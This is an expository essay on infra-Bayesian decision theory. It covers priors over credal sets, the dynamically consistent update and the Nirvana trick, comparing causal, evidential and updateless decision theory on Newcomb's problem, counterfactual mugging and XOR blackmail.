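Both hypotheses allow p = 0.9, where T never gives a reward, so the infra-Bayesian agent assigns T a value of 0. No prior over p could reproduce the agent's values for both arms, because under any prior where R has a value of 0.64, T has a value of about 0.47.

Bayesian expected utility and plain maximin are the two extremes of this rule. If each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the adversary has no choice to make, and the mixture is an ordinary Bayesian average. If the agent has only one hypothesis, or combines all its hypotheses by union, the prior has no effect and the rule is maximin. An agent can also nest mixtures and unions, for example by forming a union of hypotheses that are themselves mixtures.

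*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests both extremes. With a single affine measure, its agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four simulated problems with two slot machines. In another test, one machine's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8. Both chances could change at every step in an unknown way. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed an average of 0.4. This test shows that the agent can work directly from the limits, but not that it performs better than every Bayesian, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

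The mixture is itself an infradistribution, so an infra-Bayesian agent is still a maximin agent, with a single combined set of possibilities. In the slot machine example, the agent acts on its next pull as if p were anywhere from 0.64 to 0.9. The prior narrows the set, so a pessimistic hypothesis affects the result only in proportion to its weight.

But the weights bring back the question of where a prior comes from. A commenter asked Kosoy how anyone could justify precise probabilities for hypotheses when the truth is too complex to be one of them. Kosoy answered that the hypotheses may still include a true but incomplete description of the world. A designer could start with a prior that favours simple worlds, then replace each world that is too hard to compute with a partial description that keeps its weight. The agent could also have Knightian uncertainty about the weights themselves.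 If the weight of hypothesis 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, the worst-case value of R is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and the agent still picks R. Using a range makes the exact prior less important, but someone still has to choose the limits of the range.

### Sudden strokes and meteors

A reader of the 2020 sequence pointed out that, in the worst case, he might have a stroke in the next few seconds and die. People don't choose plans by how well they would work in that case, so it is unclear why an AI should.

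Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't do this, because it has a prior over many hypotheses and considers the worst case only within each one. One of these hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can learn this and plan accordingly. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn.

Another commenter imagined an agent playing a slot machine in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling. Appel answered that a hypothesis doesn't affect the decision if every policy does equally well under it. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.95 to the hypothesis that the game will go on normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen. If the second hypothesis has the same worst case for every policy, it doesn't affect the choice, just as a shared disaster didn't affect the choice of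 the agent that trusted one distribution with weight 1 − ε. The same is true of a hypothesis under which a meteor brings everlasting bliss whatever the agent does.

The infra-Bayesian rule improves on that earlier case by allowing the trusted part to be a whole credal set. The agent needs to be fairly confident of some partial description of the world, but not of exact probabilities for everything in it.

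The commenter answered that a meteor might not make all actions equally pointless, because an agent about to die might still gain something by saying goodbye to its friends. The table shows invented lower expectations for three plans under each hypothesis.

| Plan | Normal (0.95) | Meteor (0.05) | Mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Phone home, then carry on | 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.952 | 0.06 |
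| Spend the day on goodbyes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.670 | 0.1 |

With the union, the agent spends the whole day on goodbyes. Appel agreed that full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor leads to this. With the mixture, the agent makes a quick phone call and then gets on with its day, because the meteor hypothesis can only justify precautions that sacrifice very little if there is no meteor. The objection therefore still applies to any agent that combines the two hypotheses by union or gives the meteor a very large weight.

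A harder case is a hypothesis under which the agent's actions affect how bad the worst case is. One reader imagined a hidden enemy that could do more harm the more energy was available to it. A worst-case agent might then burn all the energy it could find, to keep it from the enemy. Appel replied that the agent would compare the costs and benefits, weighted by the prior. If q is the weight of the enemy hypothesis, the agent acts normally as long as

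(1 − q) × (loss from burning energy in a normal world) > q × (gain from burning it if there is an enemy).

If the loss is 0.6 and the gain is 0.5, the agent burns the energy only if q is above about 0.55.

Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight q can change the difference in value between two policies by at most q. This keeps unlikely hypotheses from dominating if the agent's ordinary decisions have large effects on utility, but they may not. Suppose 0 represents human extinction and 1 a long and flourishing future. Two ordinary plans might then differ in value by only one in a million. A doomsday hypothesis with a weight of one in ten thousand would outweigh that difference if the otherwise worse plan improved the worst case under that hypothesis by 0.1. This is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss controls an agent's choices. Bayesian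 agents have the same problem, so the worst-case rule isn't its only cause, and a prior over hypotheses doesn't fully solve it.

The most serious difficulty is that the rule assumes the worst case for anything a hypothesis leaves open. Suppose a hypothesis specifies that arm R pays with probability at least 0.7 but puts no limit on meteors. If the agent's utility is 0 whenever it dies, the credal set includes distributions under which a meteor always kills it, and the lower expectation is 0 for every arm. The hypothesis then has no effect on the agent's choice, so the agent can't use the information about R. Appel conceded a similar problem for an agent that knows only that the next position in a game will be a legal chess position. Every move could be followed by checkmate, so this hypothesis is too loose to guide the agent's play.

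An incomplete hypothesis is therefore useful only if it limits the dangers that matter to the agent's utility. The rule that all even bits are 0 can guide an agent that bets only on even bits, because the odd bits don't affect its winnings. The commenter who raised the meteor example suggested that the agent's utility could count only its gambling wins, but also noted that ignoring a meteor that can only make things worse is a form of optimism. The agent would then have no reason to take shelter. Kosoy's answer to the stroke objection works when some hypothesis with enough weight limits the chance of a stroke. If no hypothesis limits that chance, the agent has no useful worst case to plan for.

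## Updating on evidence without abandoning the plan

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to follow its original plan after making an observation. A Bayesian that has chosen the best complete policy is dynamically consistent, because after each observation Bayes' rule gives probabilities under which the rest of that policy is still best. A maximin agent can lose dynamic consistency if it updates its credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately.

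### A plan that reverses itself

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn to demonstrate the problem. A third of the marbles in the urn are red and the rest are blue or yellow. Someone draws a marble and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or blue and receives 1 if the bet is right.

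Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or yellow, and the plan to bet on red wins if it is red or yellow. These are Ellsberg's bets IV and III. The blue plan guarantees at least a 2/3 chance of winning and the red plan at least 1/3, so maximin picks blue.

Now the agent hears "not yellow". Let x be the probability of blue before the draw, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Conditioning each distribution gives

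P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + x),

which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red now guarantees 1/3 and blue guarantees 0, so the agent switches to red. If it can randomise, it does better still by tossing a coin between the colours, which guarantees 1/2. But that also abandons the plan, because judged from the start the coin toss guarantees only 1/2 where blue guaranteed 2/3.

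The agent can foresee this, so if it can't randomise, it would pay up to 1/3 before the draw to commit to blue.

The reversal happens because the worst case for blue changes. If the urn contains no blue marbles, a bet on blue cannot win, but yellow is then as common as it can be. Before the draw, the agent counted the likely win on yellow as compensation for the loss on blue, and conditioning removes that compensation. Conditioning also ignores the announcement's probability under each distribution, which was only 1/3 if there are no blue marbles and 1 if there are no yellow ones.

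### The infra-Bayesian update

Appel and Kosoy's update keeps both pieces of information. Let D be the observed event, and let g be the utility that the agent's plan would have earned if D had not happened. The agent updates each affine measure (λμ, b) in its infradistribution as follows:

1. Restrict the measure to D by giving probability 0 to every history that the observation rules out. Leave the other probabilities as they are, even though they no longer add up to 1.
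2. Add to the offset b the expected value of g over the histories just ruled out, multiplied by the scale factor λ.
3. Renormalise the whole set. Subtract one constant from every offset and divide everything by another, so that a utility of 0 everywhere in D has the value 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere in D has the value 1.

Restriction alone would make matters worse. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. After restriction, no policy can be worth more than 0.01 under the second, so the second would nearly always be the worst case because it predicted the observation badly. The offset corrects this by adding back the value the plan would have earned in the other 99% of cases.

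In the urn example, D is "not yellow" and g is 1, the payment on yellow. The table shows three of the possible compositions after the first two steps.

| Probability of blue (x) | Remaining weight on red | Remaining weight on blue | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

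The lowest value is 1/3 for a bet on red and 2/3 for a bet on blue, as before the draw. The third step changes nothing, because the smallest offset is already 0 and a certain win is already worth 1. So the agent bets on blue, as it planned.

The same thing happens in general. Let V(f) be the lower expectation, before the update, of getting utility f if D happens and g if it doesn't. After the update, the value of f is

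(V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)).

Only V(f) depends on what the agent does next. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant don't change the order of the options, so the agent ranks them exactly as it would have at the start, given what it planned to do elsewhere.

If the set contains a single probability distribution μ, then V(f) = μ(D) · E_μ[f | D] + c, where c is the expected value of g outside D. Here c cancels, leaving E_μ[f | D], which is Bayes' rule. With several distributions, c differs from one to another and doesn't cancel, so a maximin agent has to keep track of what might have happened outside D, which a Bayesian can ignore.

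When an agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it updates each one separately, multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its V(1) − V(0), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a hypothesis with a single distribution, V(1) − V(0) is just the probability of the observation, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. In general, it measures how much success after the observation could raise the guaranteed value. If a hypothesis implies that nothing the agent does from now on can raise that value, its weight falls to 0.

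The update is also fairly easy to compute in small problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* notes that the first two steps turn straight lines into straight lines, so they never create new corners in the set and the agent only has to update the corners it already stores.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

The drawback is that the agent no longer has beliefs separate from its preferences. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the urn. Under one, the urn has thirty marbles of each colour, and under the other, the mix of blue and yellow is unknown. The agent then learns that the drawn marble is not yellow.

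| Payment on yellow | Multiplier for the known mix | Multiplier for the unknown mix | New weight of the known mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/5 |

The same announcement that the marble isn't yellow raises the weight of the known mix if yellow would have paid nothing and lowers it if yellow would have paid 1, even though neither payment will be made. Because the weights depend on these payoffs, they aren't probabilities in the usual sense. Appel and Kosoy interpret them as measuring how much the agent cares about what happens under each hypothesis. If someone asked the agent how likely the known mix was, its answer would depend on its goals.

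Like Appel's update for infrafunctions, this update can depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in.

| Coin | Agent says | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
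| Heads | heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | tails | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands heads, an agent that conditions on this rates the two answers equally. If an agent that uses offsets would have said "tails" after tails, its offsets are 0.5 and 0.25 for the two environments. Saying "heads" then has a worst-case value of 0.25 and saying "tails" has 0.5, so it says "tails". If it would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" then has a worst-case value of 0.25 and saying "tails" has 0, so it should say "heads".

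A reader of the 2020 sequence asked why an agent that has seen heads should care about any of this. The reader raised the reward for saying "heads" after heads in environment 2 from 0 to 0.1. Among the outcomes still possible, "heads" then guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees nothing, yet the infra-Bayesian agent says "tails". Another reader imagined an agent that knows only the top half of the table and picks "heads" arbitrarily. A voice then tells it that the situation depended on a coin toss and describes the bottom half. The agent's options and rewards haven't changed, but after updating it now prefers "tails".

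Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since a prior is subjective and nothing forces an agent to respect its earlier opinions. The update describes what the earlier self would want if it could control its successors. This matters for learning algorithms because designers state their performance guarantees relative to the prior. Kosoy accepted that an agent may have reason to trust its later reasoning more, for example after running computations it couldn't run before.

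That reply explains what the update is for, but someone who cares only about consequences that are still possible can reasonably reject it. Economists call this attitude consequentialism. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's later work among the studies that keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. It also suggests why a policy maker might keep dynamic consistency instead. In health care, for instance, people may care how someone reached a decision as well as its outcome.

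Hanany and Klibanoff's urn shows that it is hard to avoid choosing between keeping a plan and considering only what can still happen. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining bets are identical whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1. But people who make the common choices in Ellsberg's problem plan to bet on red in the first case and blue in the second. An agent that considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both cases, so it has to abandon one of those plans. Hill (2020) disputes this framing, arguing that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version is compatible with such choices.

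Keeping track of every unrealised branch also takes a lot of computation, so one commenter suggested that a limited agent should be consistent only where someone could exploit its inconsistency. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but suspected that in some environments an agent could remember only the current state and lose little.

### When conditioning is the right response

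Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the reversal with two games against a bookmaker who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookmaker picks a distribution from the credal set before anyone sees the evidence. In the second, the bookmaker picks after seeing the evidence. They prove that the original maximin plan is the agent's equilibrium strategy in the first game, and that conditioning each distribution on the evidence and then applying maximin is the equilibrium strategy in the second. On this account, an agent that reverses its plan has switched from the first game to the second.

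The timing matters because an early choice has lasting effects. In one of their examples, the agent sees a signal, 0 or 1, and must predict whether an event will happen. Under distribution A, the signal is 0 with probability 0.9, and under distribution B, it is 1 with probability 0.9. Under both, the event happens 90% of the time after the more common signal and 10% of the time after the rarer one.

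If the bookmaker must choose before the signal, a signal of 0 is evidence for distribution A and a signal of 1 is evidence for B. Either way, the event will probably happen. An agent that always predicts the event is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 under both distributions. An agent that conditions on the signal knows only that the event's probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, so it tosses a coin and is right half the time. If the bookmaker chooses after the signal, the signal carries no information about that choice, and the coin toss is best.

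For a physical urn, the early game is the better model, since nobody changes the marbles after the announcement. The late game is the better model when an opponent sees the same evidence as the agent and can still act on it. There, new information can leave the agent worse off, because the opponent may make better use of it. Grünwald and Halpern also show that an agent in the early game can't always recover its plan by conditioning on some less specific event. In a version of the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show host opens one of three doors, conditioning on any such event gives the wrong answer.

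Another response is to allow only credal sets for which the two games have the same solution. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, assume a consequentialist axiom, that an agent's preferences after an observation ignore everything it has ruled out. They prove that a maximin agent satisfying this axiom is dynamically consistent only if its credal set is rectangular. Rectangular here means that nature can combine the probability of an observation under one distribution with what follows it under another. The agent must then update by conditioning each distribution on what it observes. They argue that without dynamic consistency, we would need a further theory of how an agent's earlier and later selves settle their disagreements.

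Any credal set can be enlarged until it is rectangular, but for the urn this means losing information. The probability of yellow lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1. The enlarged set allows every combination of these values, including one where the probability of yellow is 0 and all the remaining marbles are red. A bet on blue then guarantees nothing, while a bet on red still guarantees 1/3. The agent prefers red to blue from the start and never changes its mind, but only because it has discarded the fact that exactly a third of the marbles are red.

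Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original credal set and condition only some of the distributions in it. If yellow pays 1, the agent can condition those under which blue is at least as likely as red, which supports its plan to bet on blue. If yellow pays 0, it conditions those under which red is at least as likely as blue. The distribution with equal amounts of red and blue belongs to both groups, so it might seem usable every time.

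They rule this out by adding a third option. In their version, the colour that corresponds to blue has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12, and the extra option pays 19/36 if the marble isn't yellow. The original plans are still best, but to follow them after the announcement, the agent must now act as if red had a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays 0, and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1. No single distribution meets both conditions. Their agent's updated beliefs are ordinary probabilities, unlike an infra-Bayesian agent's, but those beliefs still depend on the choice it faces.

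*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) proposes a rule that also discards some distributions, but keeps those that made the evidence sufficiently likely, whatever the payoffs. In the strictest version, the agent keeps only the distributions that made "not yellow" most likely. For the urn, this leaves only x = 2/3, so the agent bets on blue. That matches the plan if yellow pays 1, but reverses the plan to bet on red if yellow pays 0. The paper defends such reversals, arguing that evidence can give an agent good reason to stop treating all its distributions alike. A weighted form of minimax regret keeps every distribution but gives less weight to those that predicted the evidence poorly.

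*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives a test for whether conditioning distorts an agent's beliefs. The test applies when all the distributions in the agent's set agree on how likely each observation is, which isn't true of the urn. It averages the updated sets for all possible observations, weighting each set by the probability of its observation. If this average is larger than the original set, conditioning has introduced beliefs that the agent never had.

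In Lim's example, an official must decide whether to approve a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is either −2 (the bad case) or 2 (the good case), with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The official believes that the effect in the target population is zero on average, so its expected value there must be −m in the bad case and m in the good case, for some m between 1 and 3. Suppose the study identifies the right case 75% of the time. After a bad result, the expected effect is −m/2, and the worst value is −1.5, when m = 3. After a good result, it is m/2, and the worst value is 0.5, when m = 1.

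These worst cases average −0.5, so conditioning makes approval look harmful on average, although the official was certain that its average effect was zero. The error comes from letting m be 3 after one result and 1 after the other. More accurate data increase the distortion, and with perfect data the average is −1. Without the belief that links the two cases, conditioning passes the test. Lim recommends conditioning only when it passes, and proves that this happens exactly when the agent has definite probabilities for everything the data could reveal and its uncertainty about the rest can be specified separately for each of those possibilities.

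### When the plan itself looks wrong

Dynamic consistency is only as valuable as the plan it protects. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give an example in which most people would want to abandon the plan. A trial assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment by tossing a fair coin. The minimax-regret rule for choosing a treatment afterwards compares

(patients on the new treatment) × (their success rate − ½)

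with the same quantity for the old one, and picks the treatment with the larger result. Suppose 1,000 patients get the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. The new treatment scores 49 and the old one 50, so the rule picks the old treatment, even though the new one succeeded 99% of the time and the old one only 55%.

This rule is also optimal for a Bayesian with a least favourable prior. Lim and Park prove that every such prior for this problem fixes the size of the difference between the true success rates, here at about 2.3 percentage points. A Bayesian with one of these priors would still believe in that difference now, although the trial's estimate is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The plan is therefore best only for someone who holds a belief that the data have almost completely ruled out.

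This example is less damaging than it looks, because 1,100 fair coin tosses would essentially never split the patients so unevenly. Judged in advance, a plan loses almost nothing by handling such a case badly. But Lim and Park also find conflicts in less unusual cases. With 1,000 patients and success rates near 0 or 1, the rule has a non-negligible chance of keeping the old treatment when a standard significance test would favour the new one. In another example, an official has two studies of a policy, and the minimax-regret rule uses only the one whose population is closer to the target. The estimated effect in that study is −0.05, so the rule rejects the policy. The estimate in the other study is 5, which suggests a benefit of more than 1 even after allowing for sampling error and the difference between the populations. An update that always preserves the original plan would preserve these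 choices too.

Lim and Park propose choosing the plan differently. The agent needs a probability m(z) for each possible set of data z, and a credal set Q(z) that it expects to use after seeing z. It then follows the rule:

choose π to maximise Σ m(z) · [min of E_P[U(π(z))] over all P in Q(z)], summed over all z,

where π(z) is the action that the policy specifies after z. Each set of data has its own term in the sum, so the best action after z is the same before and after the agent sees it. Q(z) doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. It could be based on a confidence region, the range of values that a statistical test doesn't reject. Lim and Park give a version for regret as well.

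This agent is consistent because it predicts how it will later want to choose and plans accordingly. In effect, it plays Grünwald and Halpern's late game from the start. In the urn example, if it conditions each distribution and has to pick a colour, it plans to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, even though planning to bet on blue would guarantee 2/3. The approach therefore suits the urn poorly, because the original credal set describes the urn well. It makes more sense for the medical trial, where the researchers know how they would interpret the results but have little reason to trust a worst case chosen before they saw any.

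## Problems with predictors

An agent has a further reason to keep to its plan if someone can predict what it will do. In an ordinary environment, what happens next depends only on what has happened so far, including the agent's past actions. In a policy-dependent environment, it also depends on the agent's policy, so what the agent would do in one situation can affect what happens in another. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the examples of a self-driving car whose driving style other drivers anticipate, and a recommendation system whose users adapt to its habits. If pedestrians know that a car always brakes for them, they may step into the road before it starts to brake.

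### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all this.

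| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, and the agent can't change what is already in the box. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, therefore recommends two-boxing. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that one-boxes can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one that two-boxes can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which calculates expected utility conditional on the action, therefore recommends one-boxing.

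The problem also affects ordinary reinforcement learners. James Bell and colleagues proved that a learner that estimates the value of each action from experience can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are all best given how the environment responds to that policy. With the prediction fixed, taking the second box always adds $1,000, so such a learner can't settle on one-boxing.

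Maximin does no better if the agent treats the contents of the opaque box as unknown. One-boxing then guarantees nothing and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent two-boxes. This happens because the credal set omits the link between the agent's policy and the prediction. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can represent this link directly, because it can assign a different credal set to each policy. But Appel and Kosoy also wanted a way to build such hypotheses from ordinary environments, which respond only to actions.

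### The Nirvana trick

Appel and Kosoy's hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction the predictor could make. In each environment, the prediction is fixed regardless of what the agent does, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives the best possible utility, which they call Nirvana.

| | Built-in prediction: one-boxing | Built-in prediction: two-boxing | Worst case |
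|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent judges each policy by its worst environment. Wrong predictions lead to Nirvana, which is never the worst result available, so they never determine a policy's value. One-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. It chooses as if the predictor had access to its policy, although no environment in the set does. If the predictor is perfect, the agent never reaches Nirvana.

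An agent that averaged over the environments would instead try to reach Nirvana. Suppose that Nirvana is worth $10 million and the agent is 90% sure that the predictor expected one-boxing. One-boxing then averages 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $10 million = $1.9 million, and two-boxing averages just over $9 million. The agent therefore two-boxes to prove the predictor wrong, which is impossible if the predictor is perfect.

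The same trick makes an agent that considers only the best case one-box, provided that a wrong prediction is assigned the worst possible utility instead of the best. The agent's best case is then $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes. The utility assigned to wrong predictions has to match the decision rule. If wrong predictions were infinitely bad, a worst-case agent would rate every policy as equally bad, and if they were infinitely good, a best-case agent would rate every policy as equally good. Because the trick works for both rules, Newcomb's problem gives us no reason to prefer the worst-case rule.

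### Why a contradiction has the best possible value

Appel at first regarded the trick as an odd hack that happened to work, but later found that it follows from the rest of the mathematics. Suppose a hypothesis describes whole histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. To work out an action's consequences, the agent updates on taking it, which rules out every history that contains a different action. The infra-Bayesian update needs a utility for the histories it rules out. When the agent updates on an observation, that utility is whatever its plan would have earned in those histories. Appel argues that when the agent updates on its own action, the utility should be 1, the highest on the scale.

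Counting the excluded histories as 1 usually makes the worst case the distribution under which the action is most likely. If one distribution gives the action a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, the action has a value of at least 0.8 under the first and at least 0.2 under the second, so the second will usually be the worst case. A distribution that rules out the action gives it a value of 1, which is Nirvana. If the excluded histories counted as 0 instead, the worst case would usually be the distribution that made the action least likely, as with observations when the update leaves out the offset.

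The minimum of an empty set has the same value. Adding possibilities to a set can never raise its minimum, so the empty set must have the highest minimum. This is 1 if utilities lie between 0 and 1, and infinity if they have no upper limit.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* avoids the need for an imaginary reward by using losses between 0 and 1 and allowing the probabilities of the outcomes to add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction, such as two-boxing when a perfect predictor foresaw one-boxing. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction again counts as the best possible result.

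This way of valuing contradictions is dangerous if the hypothesis also assigns definite probabilities to the agent's own actions. Suppose that going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but that cosmic rays occasionally reverse the agent's decision and ruin everything, which is worth 0. The agent believes that it will go left with probability 0.999, and will otherwise go right because of cosmic rays. The two actions then have these values:

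left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006

right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

The agent goes right only because it was unlikely to. By the same reasoning, it might launch a missile because it was almost certain that it wouldn't. To fix this, Appel leaves the agent's choice open by using two distributions. The agent intends to go left in one and right in the other, and in each there is a 0.001 chance that it does the opposite. Going left is still worth 0.4006, but going right is now worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, so the agent still goes right, now because right is better.

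### Is this just evidential decision theory?

One reader objected that the infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem behaves exactly like an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to wrong predictions. That is correct for this problem, where the agent observes nothing before it chooses. The two can choose differently after an observation, as they do in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

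In Nesov's example, an honest and perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the offer will not be repeated. Paying now brings the agent nothing, so an agent following either evidential or causal decision theory refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

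The infra-Bayesian agent again considers one environment for each prediction. Nirvana's payoff can be as low as $10,000 here, the best ordinary payoff.

| Policy | Built-in prediction: pays | Built-in prediction: refuses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 | 0 + 5,000 = 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first number in each sum comes from heads and the second from tails. The agent pays, even after seeing the coin land tails. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the heads branch as an offset, which is 5,000 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the agent still compares the same totals.

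*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also works through XOR blackmail, where evidential reasoning loses money. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do sends a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases, when there are no termites and the owner will pay, or when there are termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays.

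But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, and it makes the letter more likely. An owner who pays gets the letter 99% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who refuses gets it only if there are termites and expects to lose $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent calculates the same two expected losses when it takes the worst case over predictions, so it refuses.

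| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

The agent is therefore much closer to updateless decision theory than to evidential decision theory. Updateless decision theory follows whichever policy looked best before any observations. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that the agent makes the same choices as updateless decision theory when the agent knows exactly how the environment responds to each policy. When the agent has a set of such environments, it picks the policy with the best worst case among them.

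Another reader therefore asked why not just combine Bayesian probabilities with updateless decision theory. For the three problems in the table, I see no reason not to. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to handle predictors when the agent can't describe the rest of the world precisely, along with an update rule that preserves the original plan.

Whether paying in the counterfactual mugging is a good policy also depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If the agent meets the second predictor with probability p and otherwise the first, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that has met the first predictor and lost the toss pays because of what it believed about predictors beforehand,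 while someone who cares only about what can still happen will keep the $100. The disagreement largely disappears if the game repeats many times, because an agent that pays then actually gains about $4,950 per round.

### Predictions that the agent never gets to disprove

The trick works only if the agent has some chance to contradict a wrong prediction. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The second box always contains $1, and a perfect predictor puts $100 in the first box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that takes only the first box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, should get $100.

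| If full | If empty | Payoff with a perfect predictor | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $100 | $1 |
| One-box | One-box | $100 | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1 | $1 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $0 |

The worst case for the first policy is an environment whose built-in prediction is that the agent always two-boxes. The first box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. It would contradict the prediction if it saw a full box, but it never sees one, so it never reaches Nirvana. The first and third policies therefore tie, and an agent that picks the third gets $1 instead of $100.

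The result is different if the predictor leaves the box empty only when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. With the original amounts of money, the best policy is then to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. An environment that wrongly predicts two-boxing has to show the agent an empty box, and the agent then contradicts the prediction by one-boxing. The trick therefore works, and the policy guarantees $1,001,000. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes the general pattern, in which the agent can make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. But the trick fails if the agent has to give something up in a good situation for that situation to arise, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of it.

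A small chance of error by the predictor solves the problem if Nirvana is infinitely good. If the predictor does the opposite of what it intended with probability 0.01, the agent sometimes sees a full box even when the built-in prediction is wrong. This gives the agent some chance of reaching Nirvana, so that environment is no longer the worst case, and the agent chooses correctly. The mathematics is tidier if Nirvana has a finite value, but then rare errors may not be enough. If Nirvana is worth $1,000, the best policy's expected value under the wrong prediction is only 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.99, although the policy earns $99.01 on average. An agent that trusted the lower figure would accept $20 to walk away from the game.

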